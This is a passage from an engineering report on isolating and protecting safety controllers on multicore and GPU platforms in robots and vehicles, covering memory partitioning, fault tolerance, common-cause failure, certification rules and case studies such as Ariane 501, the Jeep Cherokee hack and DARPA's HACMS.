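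Many newer Arm chips can divide their shared cache in hardware. The DynamIQ Shared Unit, which contains this cache, splits the 16 slots of every cache set into four groups and assigns the groups to cores. Pradhan and colleagues found that neither hardware nor software partitioning was consistently better. Hardware partitioning is easier to set up, although they had to change the firmware on their boards because it locks the partitioning settings by default.

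Partitioning the cache often helped, but not against the worst traffic. On the RK3568, it only reduced the slowdown from 6.2 times to 6.1 times, because the chip detects long runs of writes and sends them around the cache, where they compete for memory. With that feature off, the slowdown was 2.2 times without partitioning and 1.72 times with it. Partitioning can also increase the slowdown. A feature-tracking program under the same kind of attack slowed by 1.59 times with the whole cache and by 2.8 times when confined to a quarter of it. On the Jetson AGX Orin, some partitions also made a program slower than no partitioning did, probably because all the cores share another cache, which the experiment did not partition.

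Programs that fit into their core's private caches hardly slowed. A simple safe controller that compares three distances with three thresholds could easily fit, but the corridor rover's safe partition probably doesn't, because it runs its own copy of Linux and ROS 2. On the Orin, which has three clusters of four cores, programs also slowed much less when the competing work ran in a different cluster, so a designer could give the safe partition a whole cluster.

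An operating system can also reserve memory banks by choosing which physical pages to allocate. On the Raspberry Pi 4, address bits 12 to 14 select one of eight banks, so the operating system could keep two of them for the safe partition. The PALLOC allocator brought this method to Linux in 2014. The method is harder to use on the Orin, which has 256 banks and computes each of the eight bits of the bank number from seven to nine address bits. Some of those address bits lie below the page boundary, so one page covers several banks and the operating system can only reserve banks in groups. Sullivan and colleagues had to reconstruct the mapping from addresses to banks by timing accesses to pairs of addresses. Reserving banks ends the competition over open rows, but requests still share the memory controller's queue and the bus.

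### Limiting memory traffic with a budget

MemGuard, a scheme from 2013, limits how much memory traffic each core may cause. As Chen, Yun and Mancuso (2026) describe in *Revisiting MemGuard Overhead*, each core gets a budget of memory accesses per period, and counters built into the processor count them. When a core reaches its budget, the counter triggers an interrupt, and MemGuard keeps the core busy with a high-priority dummy task. At the start of the next period, a timer restores the budget and the core resumes its work.

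If core $i$ has budget $q_i$ and $Q$ is the total available for one period, the budgets must satisfy $\sum_i q_i \le Q$, as *Analysis of Dynamic Memory Bandwidth Regulation in Multi-core Real-Time Systems* (2018) sets out. For the ZCU102, Chen and colleagues estimate a sustainable bandwidth of 1,000 MB/s, which is 15,625 accesses of 64 bytes per millisecond. A designer could give the safety core 40% of this, or 6,250 accesses, and the three other cores 3,125 each. The safety task in the earlier example, with 10,000 accesses in 3 milliseconds, would fit within its budget.

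These budgets ensure that each core gets its share of the bandwidth, but accesses can still take longer than when the other cores are idle. Sullivan and colleagues simulated a four-core chip with eight memory banks, on which the worst traffic slowed a test program by 6.2 times. To keep the slowdown to about 10%, they had to lower the other three cores' combined budget to 53 MB/s, or about 828 accesses per 1-millisecond period.

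The remaining delay is about as large as expected. On the simulated chip, 828 accesses to one bank occupy it for at most 39 microseconds. A write can require two accesses, because the cache first reads the line and later writes it back. The other cores can therefore block the bank for about 78 microseconds in every millisecond, or nearly 8% of the time.

The budget severely reduces throughput, leaving the three cores about 1% of the more than 5 GB/s they could read without a limit. The limit has to be this low because the scheme can't detect whether all the traffic is going to one bank. Sullivan and colleagues propose counting accesses to each bank separately, which allows up to 53 MB/s per bank, or 424 MB/s in total. Seven ordinary programs then ran 5.74 times faster on average than under the single budget, while the protected program slowed by a factor of at most 1.13. However, this method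 requires new hardware inside the shared cache.

The choice of period has a smaller effect on performance. *ETM2* (2026) notes that MemGuard's period is typically 1 millisecond, long enough for a core to use its whole budget in one burst. A shorter period causes more interrupts. An earlier comparison reported that a 32-microsecond period slows programs by a factor of 1.79, but Chen and colleagues found that its test program had run on the one core that handled MemGuard's timer for all the others. With a newer version of MemGuard, the factor was 1.09.

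MemGuard normally runs inside the Linux kernel. On a partitioned machine, it would have to move into the hypervisor, because an intruder who controlled the learned controller's copy of Linux could otherwise remove the memory-bandwidth budget.

Hardware could do all this with less overhead. Arm's MPAM specification lets caches and memory controllers identify which partition each request comes from and apply limits such as minimum and maximum bandwidth. *Multi-Objective Memory Bandwidth Regulation and Cache Partitioning for Multicore Real-Time Systems* (May 2025) reported that no off-the-shelf platform implemented it. Zhang and Ma found it switched off on the DGX Spark. Intel's comparable technology has been on the market for years, but earlier tests found it too weak for real-time guarantees even at its strictest setting. Neither offers control over individual banks.

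### Graphics processors and neural accelerators

A memory budget that counts only the accesses of processor cores does not limit the graphics processor. This is a serious gap because neural networks move large amounts of data. A language model with 8 billion parameters reads about 15.2 GB to produce one token, roughly a word. If a designer limited it to the 1 GB/s that the memory can guarantee in the worst case, each token would take about 15 seconds.

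Limiting the language model to less of the graphics processor does not solve the problem. Zhang and Ma reduced it from 48 streaming multiprocessors (groups of computing units) to 8, the minimum the system allows, and the robot tasks remained almost as slow as before. Even a few streaming multiprocessors can keep many more memory requests waiting than a processor core can, and software on the DGX Spark cannot measure or divide the memory bandwidth.

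Zhang and Ma's scheduler, also called Ripple, divides a neural network's work into groups of layers and can pause between them. It needs these pauses because a single token takes about 70 milliseconds, longer than most of the robot tasks' deadlines. It uses each robot task's deadline and recent running times to estimate how many bytes the graphics processor can still move before the task would be late. Each layer reads a known amount of data, so the scheduler can admit only the groups that fit.

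Ripple kept the share of late robot tasks within its target of 2%. For a task that runs 20 times a second, that target allows one late result every 2.5 seconds. That may be fine for updating a map, but it is too often for emergency braking. Ripple also relies on the software that runs the network to pause when told, so it offers little protection if that software is compromised.

A safety function that itself needs the graphics processor, for instance to process camera images, may have to wait while other processes use it. Bakita and Anderson write in *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems* that Nvidia's hardware gives each process a time slice, interrupts whatever is still running when the slice ends and moves on to the next process. *GCAPS* (2024) describes the same rotation on Nvidia's embedded Tegra chips. Engineers often describe graphics processors as unable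 to interrupt a running job, but this is true at most of jobs from the same process. Even so, urgent work has to wait for its turn. With three processes and slices of 2 milliseconds, a 5-millisecond job that has just missed its turn waits 4 milliseconds before each of its three slices and finishes after 17 milliseconds, plus switching time.

Taking turns also wastes capacity. In Bakita and Anderson's example, an image-recognition network used only 40% of a graphics processor's multiprocessors on average. To reduce this waste, Nvidia's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several processes side by side. But Bakita and Anderson found that when two processes are each allotted half of the processor, MPS can give both the same half. They worked this out from debugging tools and patents because Nvidia publishes little about its schedulers. Their own tool, nvtaskset, enforces stricter boundaries through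 hardware functions that MPS also uses. It is doubtful that a certification authority would accept a safety argument based on undocumented functions.

Nvidia's strongest option is Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides the processor into fixed hardware partitions. Bakita and Anderson measured an overhead of 6% to 15% when MIG was available only on data-centre products. It has since reached the Jetson Thor with the JetPack 7.2 software. Nvidia promises "deterministic multiworkload execution" on that platform in *Deploy Agentic-Ready AI at the Edge with Memory Efficiency*, and its documentation, *Multi-Instance GPU (MIG)*, describes "hardware-level isolation".

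These descriptions may apply only to the computing units. In *NVIDIA GPU in Kubernetes (MicroK8s) on Nvidia Jetson AGX Thor*, a user who tried the feature reports that the system lists every partition with 0 GB of memory, which would make sense if the partitions all share the board's single memory. *PairSight* found that two jobs running on separate multiprocessors still delay each other in the shared cache and memory. An engineer would have to measure any such delays on the Thor before relying on MIG for a safety deadline.

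Dedicated neural accelerators usually share memory with the safe controller, so moving the network to one does not by itself protect the controller. Zhang and Ma mention a scheduler for phones that throttles a neural accelerator to protect the app in use. This works well on phones because the processor cores can use nearly all the bandwidth that throttling frees. On the DGX Spark, the cores can use at most 60% of the total bandwidth, so slowing the graphics processor leaves some of it idle.

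### Why the longest measured time is not a bound

The worst-case execution time is a limit that no run can exceed. The longest time observed in tests shows only that the limit is at least that high. On a simple processor with documented timing, engineers can calculate a limit from the program's longest path and the slowest possible time for each instruction. On a commercial multicore chip, they would also need to know how long a request can wait at each stage on its way to memory, which manufacturers often do not publish. For example, Arm does not document whether its shared cache scrambles addresses, so Pradhan and colleagues had to test it.

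Testing with the heaviest memory load can greatly underestimate the worst-case slowdown. On Sullivan and colleagues' simulated chip, the test program took 2.1 times as long when three cores read from all the memory banks at over 5 GB/s. It took 6.2 times as long under writes to a single bank at less than 1 GB/s, far above the 3.2 that a 50% safety margin on the first result would allow. Pradhan and colleagues found that heavier use of a shared cache doesn't always cause more interference either. Interference was often worst when the competing program's data just filled the cache, and it fell when the program used more.

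Power management adds to the uncertainty. The DGX Spark changes its clock speeds with temperature, so the same work may run faster in a cool laboratory than in a hot vehicle. For similar reasons, *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) repeated its experiments on a larger Jetson board where power was not the limiting factor.

Memory access budgets make a bound on delay easier to justify. If the other cores can make at most 828 accesses in each millisecond, the delay they cause at the memory banks is limited regardless of what software they run. The engineer still has to account for the shared cache, the bus and every device that accesses memory outside the budget, especially the graphics processor.

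### What AMC 20-193 requires

Aviation authorities let applicants use multicore chips if they can show that they have controlled interference. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains how in *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a counterpart, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024). The European document applies when at least two cores are active and the chip or any of its software is of level A, B or C. It is not mandatory, but applicants who use another method must ensure an equivalent level of safety.

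EASA uses the term "interference channel" for any property of the platform that may cause interference, such as a shared cache. The applicant must identify these channels and verify that the countermeasures work. For levels A and B, the applicant must also show that the combined demand for memory and other resources never exceeds what the chip can supply, even in the worst case. All software must have enough time to finish when it all runs together on the real chip in its final configuration. EASA considers simulations less likely to reveal errors because the chips' internal mechanisms are proprietary.

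"Robust partitioning", the strictest form of isolation, means that no partition can exceed its share of memory, execution time or other resources, whatever the other cores are doing. If the applicant proves it, they can determine each program's worst-case execution time separately. Otherwise, any program still exposed to interference needs an analysis confirmed by tests with all the software running. In a machine with a learned controller, each new version of the neural network could then require new timing tests for the safe controller, even if nobody had changed the safe controller's code.

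The rules for graphics processors leave some room for interpretation. EASA exempts cores that are connected only by conventional data buses and do not share memory, a cache or the chip's internal interconnect. It says that these can include graphics processors under the control of another core. A graphics processor on a Jetson board shares memory with the processor cores, so an applicant should probably assume that the exemption does not apply.

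EASA also expects applicants for levels A and B to plan for failures inside the chip, and suggests a "safety net" that is independent of the chip. In a small robot, the safety net could be a microcontroller with its own memory that stops the motors when the main chip misses a deadline.

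## How does the platform keep working when hardware fails?

Partitions, schedules and memory budgets depend on the chip working correctly. But cosmic radiation can flip a bit in memory, years of vibration can crack a solder joint, and a loose connector can cut the power. Engineers call these random faults because they affect one part at an unpredictable time. A second copy of the part protects well against them because it is unlikely to fail during the same trip.

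A design fault is a mistake in the circuit, the software or the specification, so every copy has it. If two identical computers receive an input that triggers the mistake, both will fail together, and so would a third.

### Detecting a hardware fault

Error-correcting memory stores check bits along with the data. Suppose a memory word has seven bits, and bits 1, 2 and 4 are check bits. Each check bit is set so that its group has an even number of ones. Bit 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, bit 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and bit 4 covers positions 4 to 7. If bit 5 flips, the groups for bits 1 and 4 each have an odd number of ones. The memory controller adds 1 and 4 to find the error at position 5, then flips that bit back. Real memory typically has 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data, enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. The controller should read through the whole memory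 regularly, so that it corrects one flip before a second occurs in the same word. Some boards keep the check bits in ordinary memory, where they use up capacity and bandwidth.

This protects stored data but not the processor's arithmetic. Many chips for cars therefore have lockstep cores, two processor cores that run the same instructions while a circuit compares their outputs at every clock cycle. One core usually runs a few cycles behind the other, so a brief voltage dip affects them at different points in the program and is unlikely to cause the same error in both. The second core adds no computing capacity, because it only repeats the first core's work. Lockstep can't detect a programming mistake, because both cores run the same program.

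A watchdog timer detects a program that has stopped. The program has to reset the timer at regular intervals, and if it doesn't, the watchdog restarts the processor or cuts power to the motors. If a background routine resets the timer, the watchdog will not react when the control loop crashes, so the safe controller should reset it only after it has read the sensors, computed a command and sent it. Stricter watchdogs also treat an early reset as a fault, which catches a program stuck in a short loop.

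The detection circuits can fail too. If the circuit that compares two lockstep cores always reports a match, nobody will notice until a core fails. Self-tests look for hidden faults like this, for example by giving the circuit two different values and checking that it raises an alarm. Tests that overwrite memory have to run at start-up, while others can run in short gaps during operation.

Many automotive chips have a safety island to respond to the alarms. This small processor has its own memory, clock and power supply, and often lockstep cores. Because its clock is separate, a watchdog on the island keeps counting even if the main clock stops. The island can then restart the main processor or stop the motors. But the two share a chip, so overheating or a cracked circuit board can disable both. A separate microcontroller is less likely to fail along with the main processor.

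### Bit flips in a neural accelerator

A bit flip often crashes an ordinary program. If it changes a memory address, for instance, the program may try to use memory outside its partition, and the memory management unit stops it. A neural network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and these operations still run when a number is wrong. The network still outputs a steering angle or a list of obstacles, which may look reasonable.

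The size of the error depends on which bit flips. Accelerators often store a network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, as 8-bit integers. A weight of 5 becomes 4 if the lowest bit flips and −123 if the highest bit flips. In 32-bit floating point, one flip can turn 0.5 into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. A simple range check would catch that value but would miss −123, which is a valid 8-bit weight.

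*AFarePart* (2025) distinguishes bit flips in the weights from bit flips in the activations, which are the intermediate results for the current input. A wrong activation normally affects one camera frame, whereas a wrong weight affects every frame until the software reloads the network. Natural causes of these flips include radiation, voltage noise and circuits that miss their timing. *AFarePart* injects faults only into the lowest bits of the weights, on the grounds that these faults are more frequent. This probably understates the problem, because radiation is as likely to hit the highest bit as the lowest.

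*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the most dangerous bit flips in the neural networks of a production driver-assistance system. The method first searches for the weight bits that change the driving most when flipped, for example by causing unintended acceleration or steering. It then chooses the moment when traffic makes the flip most harmful. It found 29.56 times as many hazardous faults as the best competing method.

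That ratio measures how well the search works, and it does not give the probability that a random flip causes a hazard. Suppose a network has 10 million 8-bit weights and 1,000 of its 80 million bits are critical. Then only one random flip in 80,000 would hit a critical bit. A test that flips a few thousand random bits would probably find nothing, so a clean result from such a test is weak evidence of safety. Zhao and colleagues consider weights held in main memory, where error correction would repair most single flips if the board has it switched on. It would not repair a wrong multiplication inside the accelerator. (Attackers can also cause flips deliberately, which calls for other defences.)

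Running a whole accelerator in lockstep would mean duplicating one of the largest parts of the chip. *Argus* (2025) describes two methods from earlier research that have less overhead. One repeats only the groups of graphics-processor threads most vulnerable to brief faults. The other, MAVFI, uses a small neural network called an autoencoder to monitor a drone's speed and time to collision, and stops an error from spreading when it detects one. MAVFI can only catch errors that make these values look abnormal, so it may miss a bit flip that moves a detected pedestrian half a metre to the side.

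### Two channels or three

Designers often duplicate the whole path from sensor data to motor command, called a channel. When two channels disagree, comparing them shows that one is wrong but not which one. The corridor rover could stop, but a fail-operational system needs either a third channel to outvote the faulty one or a separate sign of which channel has failed, such as a lockstep alarm. *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles* compares the reliability of these two arrangements, usually called 2oo3 ("two out of three") and 1oo2D ("one out of two with diagnostics").

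To tolerate $f$ computers that give wrong answers, a majority vote needs $2f + 1$ computers in total. If a failed computer always goes silent, $f + 1$ are enough, because any answer that arrives is correct. *Resilience through Automated Adaptive Configuration for Distribution and Replication* (2025) chose a primary computer with a backup because voting needs more computers, in a model of the open-source driving software Autoware. The model also assumes a real-time network, which limits message delays. Without that limit, the backup could not distinguish a failed primary from a slow one.

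The backup also has to be ready in time. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) describes backups in hot standby, which run all the time, and in cold standby, which start only when needed. At 50 km/h, a backup that took 2 seconds to start would leave the car without control for 28 metres. Like Simplex, the hot-standby design pairs a normal path that has no safety rating with a reduced safety path, which meets ASIL D, the strictest level of the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262.

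Voting works well for yes-or-no questions. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how BMW's Personal Pilot L3 uses it. The system drives by itself but may ask the driver to take over. It normally follows a plan based on all its sensors together, while each sensor channel separately checks whether the car is violating a safety constraint. If two or more constraints are violated, the car switches to a safe fallback path. This prevents a single blind sensor from hiding a danger or a single false alarm from triggering an emergency stop.

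ISO 26262 lets engineers develop each of several channels less rigorously only if each channel can meet the original safety requirement by itself. In a two-out-of-three vote, no channel can trigger the fallback alone, so the lower standard would be hard to justify.

### Why a vote cannot choose a driving plan

Suppose a box lies in the road. One computer plans to pass it on the left, another on the right, and the third plans to stop. All three plans may be safe, but none has a majority. Averaging the left and right plans would steer the car into the box. Even identical computers can disagree like this if one receives a lidar scan slightly later than the others.

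Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz make the same point about lane geometry in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*. They run Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Their solution divides the work among a primary system, a guardian and a fallback. The primary and the fallback each predict where the lane is, and the guardian only decides whether the primary's prediction is valid. The car uses the primary's prediction if it is valid and the fallback's if it is not. Mobileye applies the same rule to complete driving plans.

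The rule turns a question with many possible answers into a yes-or-no question. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that each system is wrong, and suppose the three fail independently. The car follows a wrong plan if the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it, which has probability $\epsilon^2$. It also does so if the guardian rejects the primary and the fallback is wrong. The guardian rejects the primary either correctly, with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$, or by mistake, with the same probability. Together this gives

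$$P_{\text{wrong}} = \epsilon^2 + 2\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\,\epsilon = 3\epsilon^2 - 2\epsilon^3$$

which is exactly the probability that a two-out-of-three vote on a yes-or-no question goes wrong. If each system errs once in 1,000 decisions, the combination errs about three times in a million.

Mobileye's scheme resembles Simplex, but the argument for it is different. In Simplex, engineers verify the safe controller, whereas Mobileye's fallback is a second complete driving system that may be as hard to verify as the primary. Nothing checks the fallback's plan after the guardian rejects the primary's. The scheme depends on the three systems making mistakes independently, and the calculation assumes that they do.

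A practical advantage of a complete second system is that the car can continue its trip. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compared several designs in tests where the preferred channel planned a dangerous path. A design with only one channel did not detect the danger. One with a simple fallback planner detected it, but disconnected the main channel and could not complete the trip. Another could enforce safe distances but had no second planner, so it couldn't drive around a pedestrian in its lane whom the main channel had failed to detect. The Safety Shell, which chooses among several channels, was just as fast after a slower, safer third channel was added.

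### When identical backups fail together

The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software, and one was a hot standby for the other. On 4 June 1996 both failed almost simultaneously. According to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the rocket left its flight path about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, then broke up and exploded.

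The software came from Ariane 4 and included a calculation that was of no use after lift-off. The calculation converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value became too large. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit did the same within one 72-millisecond cycle. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, and the computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

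The shutdown was intentional. The designers had assumed that any such error would be a random hardware fault, which is best handled by switching the unit off and relying on the other one. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* advises against running software in flight that the rocket does not need, and says that sensors should never stop sending "best-effort data". The second recommendation conflicts with designs that need a failed computer to stop transmitting. A reasonable compromise is to keep sending the data with a warning attached, so that the receiver can ignore it while a better source is available.

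### How a 1% common cause dominates

A common-cause failure is one cause that defeats several supposedly independent parts. Engineers often estimate its effect by assuming that a fraction $\beta$ of all computer failures affects every copy at once. If each computer has a probability $p$ of failing during an hour, the probability of losing both is about

$$P_{\text{both}} \approx \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2 + \beta p$$

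The squared term is the probability that the two computers fail separately, and the second term is the probability that a common cause makes both fail. If $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and $\beta$ is 1%, the first term is about 1 in 100 million and the second is 1 in a million, so common causes account for about 99% of the cases in which both computers fail.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing every computer in an hour |
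|---|---|
| One computer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two, fully independent | 1 in 100 million |
| Two, with a 1% common-cause share | About 1 in 1 million |
| Three, with a 1% common-cause share | About 1 in 1 million |
| Two, with a 1% share and the backup tested every 1,000 hours | About 1 in 170,000 |

A third computer barely helps, because the common cause disables it as well. The last row includes a fault in the backup that nobody notices until the next test. When the car needs the backup, it has been running for an average of 500 hours since its last test, so there is about a 5% chance that it has already failed. Testing the backup before every trip would help more here than adding another computer.

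The difference is large for a fleet. SiliconANGLE's *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous driving system* (2026) puts Waymo's fleet at about 4,000 robotaxis. At 10 hours of driving per vehicle per day and the table's invented failure rates, a car somewhere in the fleet would lose both computers about once every seven years if failures were fully independent, and about every 25 days with a 1% common-cause share.

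The same problem affects Mobileye's calculation. If each system has an error rate of 1 in 1,000, independent errors cause about three wrong plans in a million. If 1% of the primary's errors also occur in the guardian, for instance because heavy rain affects the sensors of both, that adds another ten in a million. The share of common errors is even harder to estimate for a learned and a verified channel, because nobody can count their shared mistakes in advance.

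Designers can lower the share by making the channels different. The *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines the outputs of several learned perception systems with a voter and adds a separate path that uses no machine learning. The separate path seems more valuable than the voter, because networks trained on similar data may overlook the same unusual object.

### What current vehicles duplicate

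Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) compares the company's computer to "two independent engines" that normally work as one unit. If one half fails, the other takes over. Waymo says both halves run "full parallel workloads", which could mean that each does all the work or that they share it. If they share it, the surviving half has to drop some tasks or run more slowly. It then has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside.

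Waymo also connects the computer directly to the vehicle's liquid cooling. If both halves use the same cooling circuit, one leak could disable both. The module contains two custom chips, presumably of the same design. Infobae's *Qué chips usan los carros Waymo que no tienen conductor* (2026) reports that AMD processors handle route planning and vehicle control. Using different kinds of chip helps against a design fault only if one can do the other's job. Waymo (2026) describes lidar and radar as the backup when the cameras' view is limited. These descriptions all come from Waymo, which cites no outside audit of the computer.

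A fault-containment unit is a part that may fail as a whole. TrustMotion's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* explains that a good architecture keeps the system running when any one of these units fails. NVIDIA puts two Thor chips on one board in its Hyperion platform and claims that this provides the redundancy for Level 4, meaning driving without a human backup in a defined area. In 2025, Mobileye described a similar board with two EyeQ6H chips and a microcontroller. Two chips are not enough to meet TrustMotion's standard if they share a power connector, because they then belong to the same fault-containment unit as far as power is concerned.

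NVIDIA does have some outside evidence. NVIDIA (2025) announced that Hyperion had passed assessments by the inspection companies TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, although the version with Thor chips was apparently still to come. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Accelerate Autonomous Vehicle Development with the NVIDIA DRIVE AGX Thor Developer Kit* (2025) lists Thor as supporting uses up to ASIL D. A carmaker could therefore build such a system with the chip, but would still have to show that the finished vehicle meets the standard.

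Two computers are also of little use if both control the same steering motor and that motor fails. A steering motor can have two sets of windings, each with its own electronics and power supply, so that about half the steering force remains after one fault. Two separate braking units can each build hydraulic pressure. Two batteries can each supply half of the vehicle, with a switch between them that isolates a short circuit before it drains both. Waymo doesn't describe any of this equipment in its post about the computer.

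Tesla's Cybercab reportedly has an electric brake actuator on each wheel and no hydraulic circuit to take over if the electrical system fails, according to Phonandroid's *Tesla a retiré du freinage de son robotaxi un élément*. The steering has no mechanical link to the wheels either. The braking claim comes from a post by someone who attended Tesla's event in Austin, so it is weaker evidence than a Tesla document would be. The car should still be able to brake if one of the four actuators fails, but without hydraulics it needs at least two independent power supplies to keep its brakes working after an electrical failure.

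## What protects the monitor and the fallback from an attacker?

A second computer protects against random faults, but an attacker who finds a way into one copy can use it on the other. Attackers can also wait for the worst moment and cause several failures at once, so the failure rates calculated above do not apply to attacks. The defence has to start from a part of the machine that the attacker cannot reach, which engineers call a root of trust. *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) identifies one in each recovery scheme it discusses. In one scheme it is a hypervisor, and in others a set of sensors or actuators that nobody has tampered with.

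### What an attacker might control

The protections that remain for the monitor and the fallback depend on whether an attacker takes over the learned controller's partition, the network link, the sensors or the channel that delivers software updates.

| The attacker controls | What still holds | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The learned controller's partition | Memory separation, the monitor's checks and the safe controller | Send harmful commands that the monitor allows, provoke repeated stops, steal data |
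| The network link | Authentication, which rejects forged commands | Jam or delay messages |
| The sensors | Software separation, which does not detect a false reading | Hide an obstacle from both controllers, or invent one |
| The update channel | Signature checks, which reject altered software | Withhold updates, or install anything if they also have the signing key |

The Simplex architecture handles an intruder best when the intruder is in the learned controller's partition. The monitor checks the attacker's commands exactly as it checks those of a faulty network, so it does not have to detect the intrusion. Nesti and colleagues simulated such an attack on their rover. But the monitor only enforces safety, so the attacker could still send a delivery robot to the wrong building.

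*A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, describes the limits of encryption on a drone's radio link. A drone can reject every unauthorised command, but designers cannot guarantee that legitimate commands will arrive, because nobody can keep an attacker off the radio spectrum. The drone therefore needs a planned response to losing the link. Cofer and colleagues see no straightforward countermeasure if an attacker steals an authorised operator's identity.

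### Checking software before it runs

Partitions stay separate only if the machine has loaded the right hypervisor. Secure boot checks this in steps. The chip first runs a small program from read-only memory. The manufacturer has permanently stored the fingerprint of a public key in the chip, and the program uses that key to check the signature on the boot loader. The boot loader then checks the hypervisor, which checks the software for each partition. If an attacker has changed even one byte of a signed program, the check fails and the chip does not run that program. Nothing checks the read-only program or the stored fingerprint, so these two are the hardware root of trust.

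Updates need the same signatures. The machine can write the new software to a second storage area, check it while parked and switch over at the next start, keeping the old copy in case the new one fails. Because a signature only proves who released the software, an old version with a known security flaw still has a valid one, and an attacker could reinstall it. To prevent this, the chip stores the version number in a counter that can only go up, and rejects any software with a lower number.

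Remote attestation lets a server check what software a machine has loaded. The server sends a random number, and the machine returns it with fingerprints of its software, signed with a key that never leaves the chip. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old answer. A fleet operator could use attestation to keep a car with unapproved software in the depot. However, the fingerprints usually describe the software as it was at start-up, so they don't change if an intruder later alters the program in memory. Secure boot also cannot detect an intruder who breaks in while the software is running.

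### How an entertainment unit reached the brakes

Researchers had been sending false messages over cars' CAN buses since 2010, but critics objected that an attacker would need physical access to the car. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) answered this objection by describing a remote attack on a 2014 Jeep Cherokee that gained control of some of its physical functions.

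Two researchers remotely hacked a Jeep through its touch-screen entertainment system. According to CERT/CC, which publishes warnings about software flaws, some of these systems had services that accepted connections from the Sprint mobile network. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* describes a test drive in which the researchers moved from the entertainment system to other systems, cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes. The Jeep ended up in a ditch. eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely* (2015) reports that Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

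The break-in to the entertainment system was dangerous, rather than just a nuisance, because messages from there could reach the vehicle controls, and an ordinary CAN message carries no proof of who sent it. CERT/CC notes that the manufacturer's safety systems reduced the effect of such attacks without fully preventing them.

A gateway between the two networks can block this route by forwarding only the messages on a fixed list. The entertainment system may need the car's speed to adjust the volume, so the gateway forwards speed readings to it but blocks any brake commands it sends. The gateway can also limit the values and frequency of the messages it has to accept from the entertainment system. Nobody should be able to reprogram the gateway from the entertainment side.

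This works less well for a learned controller, because it has to send steering commands. The gateway can check that the commands are within range, but the monitor still has to check whether they are safe.

### The HACMS helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested partitioning against a red team of professional attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). The main test aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 2.1-tonne helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. It has a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and manages a camera, and a flight computer, which controls the aircraft. The mission computer originally ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux, with no protection between components. The red team compromised this software within an hour through configuration and memory flaws in third-party components. DARPA's *HACMS* reports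 that they then took over the flight computer.

Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the project's final report, describes the new design. The developers put seL4 on the mission computer and rewrote the flight-management functions in Ivory, a language that rules out many memory errors. They added components that authenticate the ground station, check which commands it may give and enforce a geo-fence, a boundary the helicopter must not cross. The camera software and the data logger stayed largely unchanged, each in its own Linux virtual machine. The developers expected the red team to start its attacks from these two.

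The flight computer received less protection. It kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a formal proof, and some of its old control code. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

The red team had all the design documents, analysis results, source code and binaries. DARPA reports that the team spent six weeks trying to break in and failed, then received access to the camera's partition and could not get out. The team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered parts of the software.

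The final flights took place by 9 February 2017. For the first attack, the red team built a USB device that posed as a keyboard and plugged into the data logger's socket. Its virus repeatedly sent the camera commands to fold away. This ruined the mission on the original software, but on the new software the virus stayed in the data logger's partition and could not affect the camera or the flight.

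The second attack started in the camera software. In one flight mode, the helicopter circles the point the camera is aimed at. Boeing altered the camera software to report a false point outside the geo-fence, imitating a supplier whose product had been compromised. seL4 could not stop this because the camera software was allowed to send that message. The geo-fence component stopped the attack by checking the helicopter's position and speed and ordering it to circle before it reached the boundary. The corridor rover combines separation and checking in the same way.

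An April 2017 demonstration on a quadcopter with similar software shows what an attacker could still damage. Attackers entered the camera's virtual machine over Wi-Fi. On an insecure version of the software, they replaced the encryption keys and landed the drone in "hostile territory". On the secure version, they could not read the keys, so they started a program that copied itself until the virtual machine crashed. This disabled the camera but not the flight controls, and the operator restored the camera within seconds by restarting its virtual machine. Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that nobody succeeded when DARPA later invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to break into the quadcopter. This is weak evidence unless we know how many hackers tried and for how long.

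The helicopter trial is strong evidence that partitioning can contain skilled attackers, but it left several things untested. DARPA describes the flight as another attempt by the red team to break out, whereas Rockwell Collins describes two attacks prepared in advance. A safety pilot could override the system throughout. The security claims for seL4 excluded attacks that exploit hardware defects, and the system was not required to prevent jamming from blocking commands. The new code for detecting whether the helicopter was on the ground ran only in simulation because testing near the ground was too risky. No neural network flew the aircraft, so the trial did not show whether a monitor can judge one's commands.

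The proofs did not make the drivers reliable either. Rockwell Collins names drivers as the largest single source of debugging time and delay.

### Restarting from a protected image

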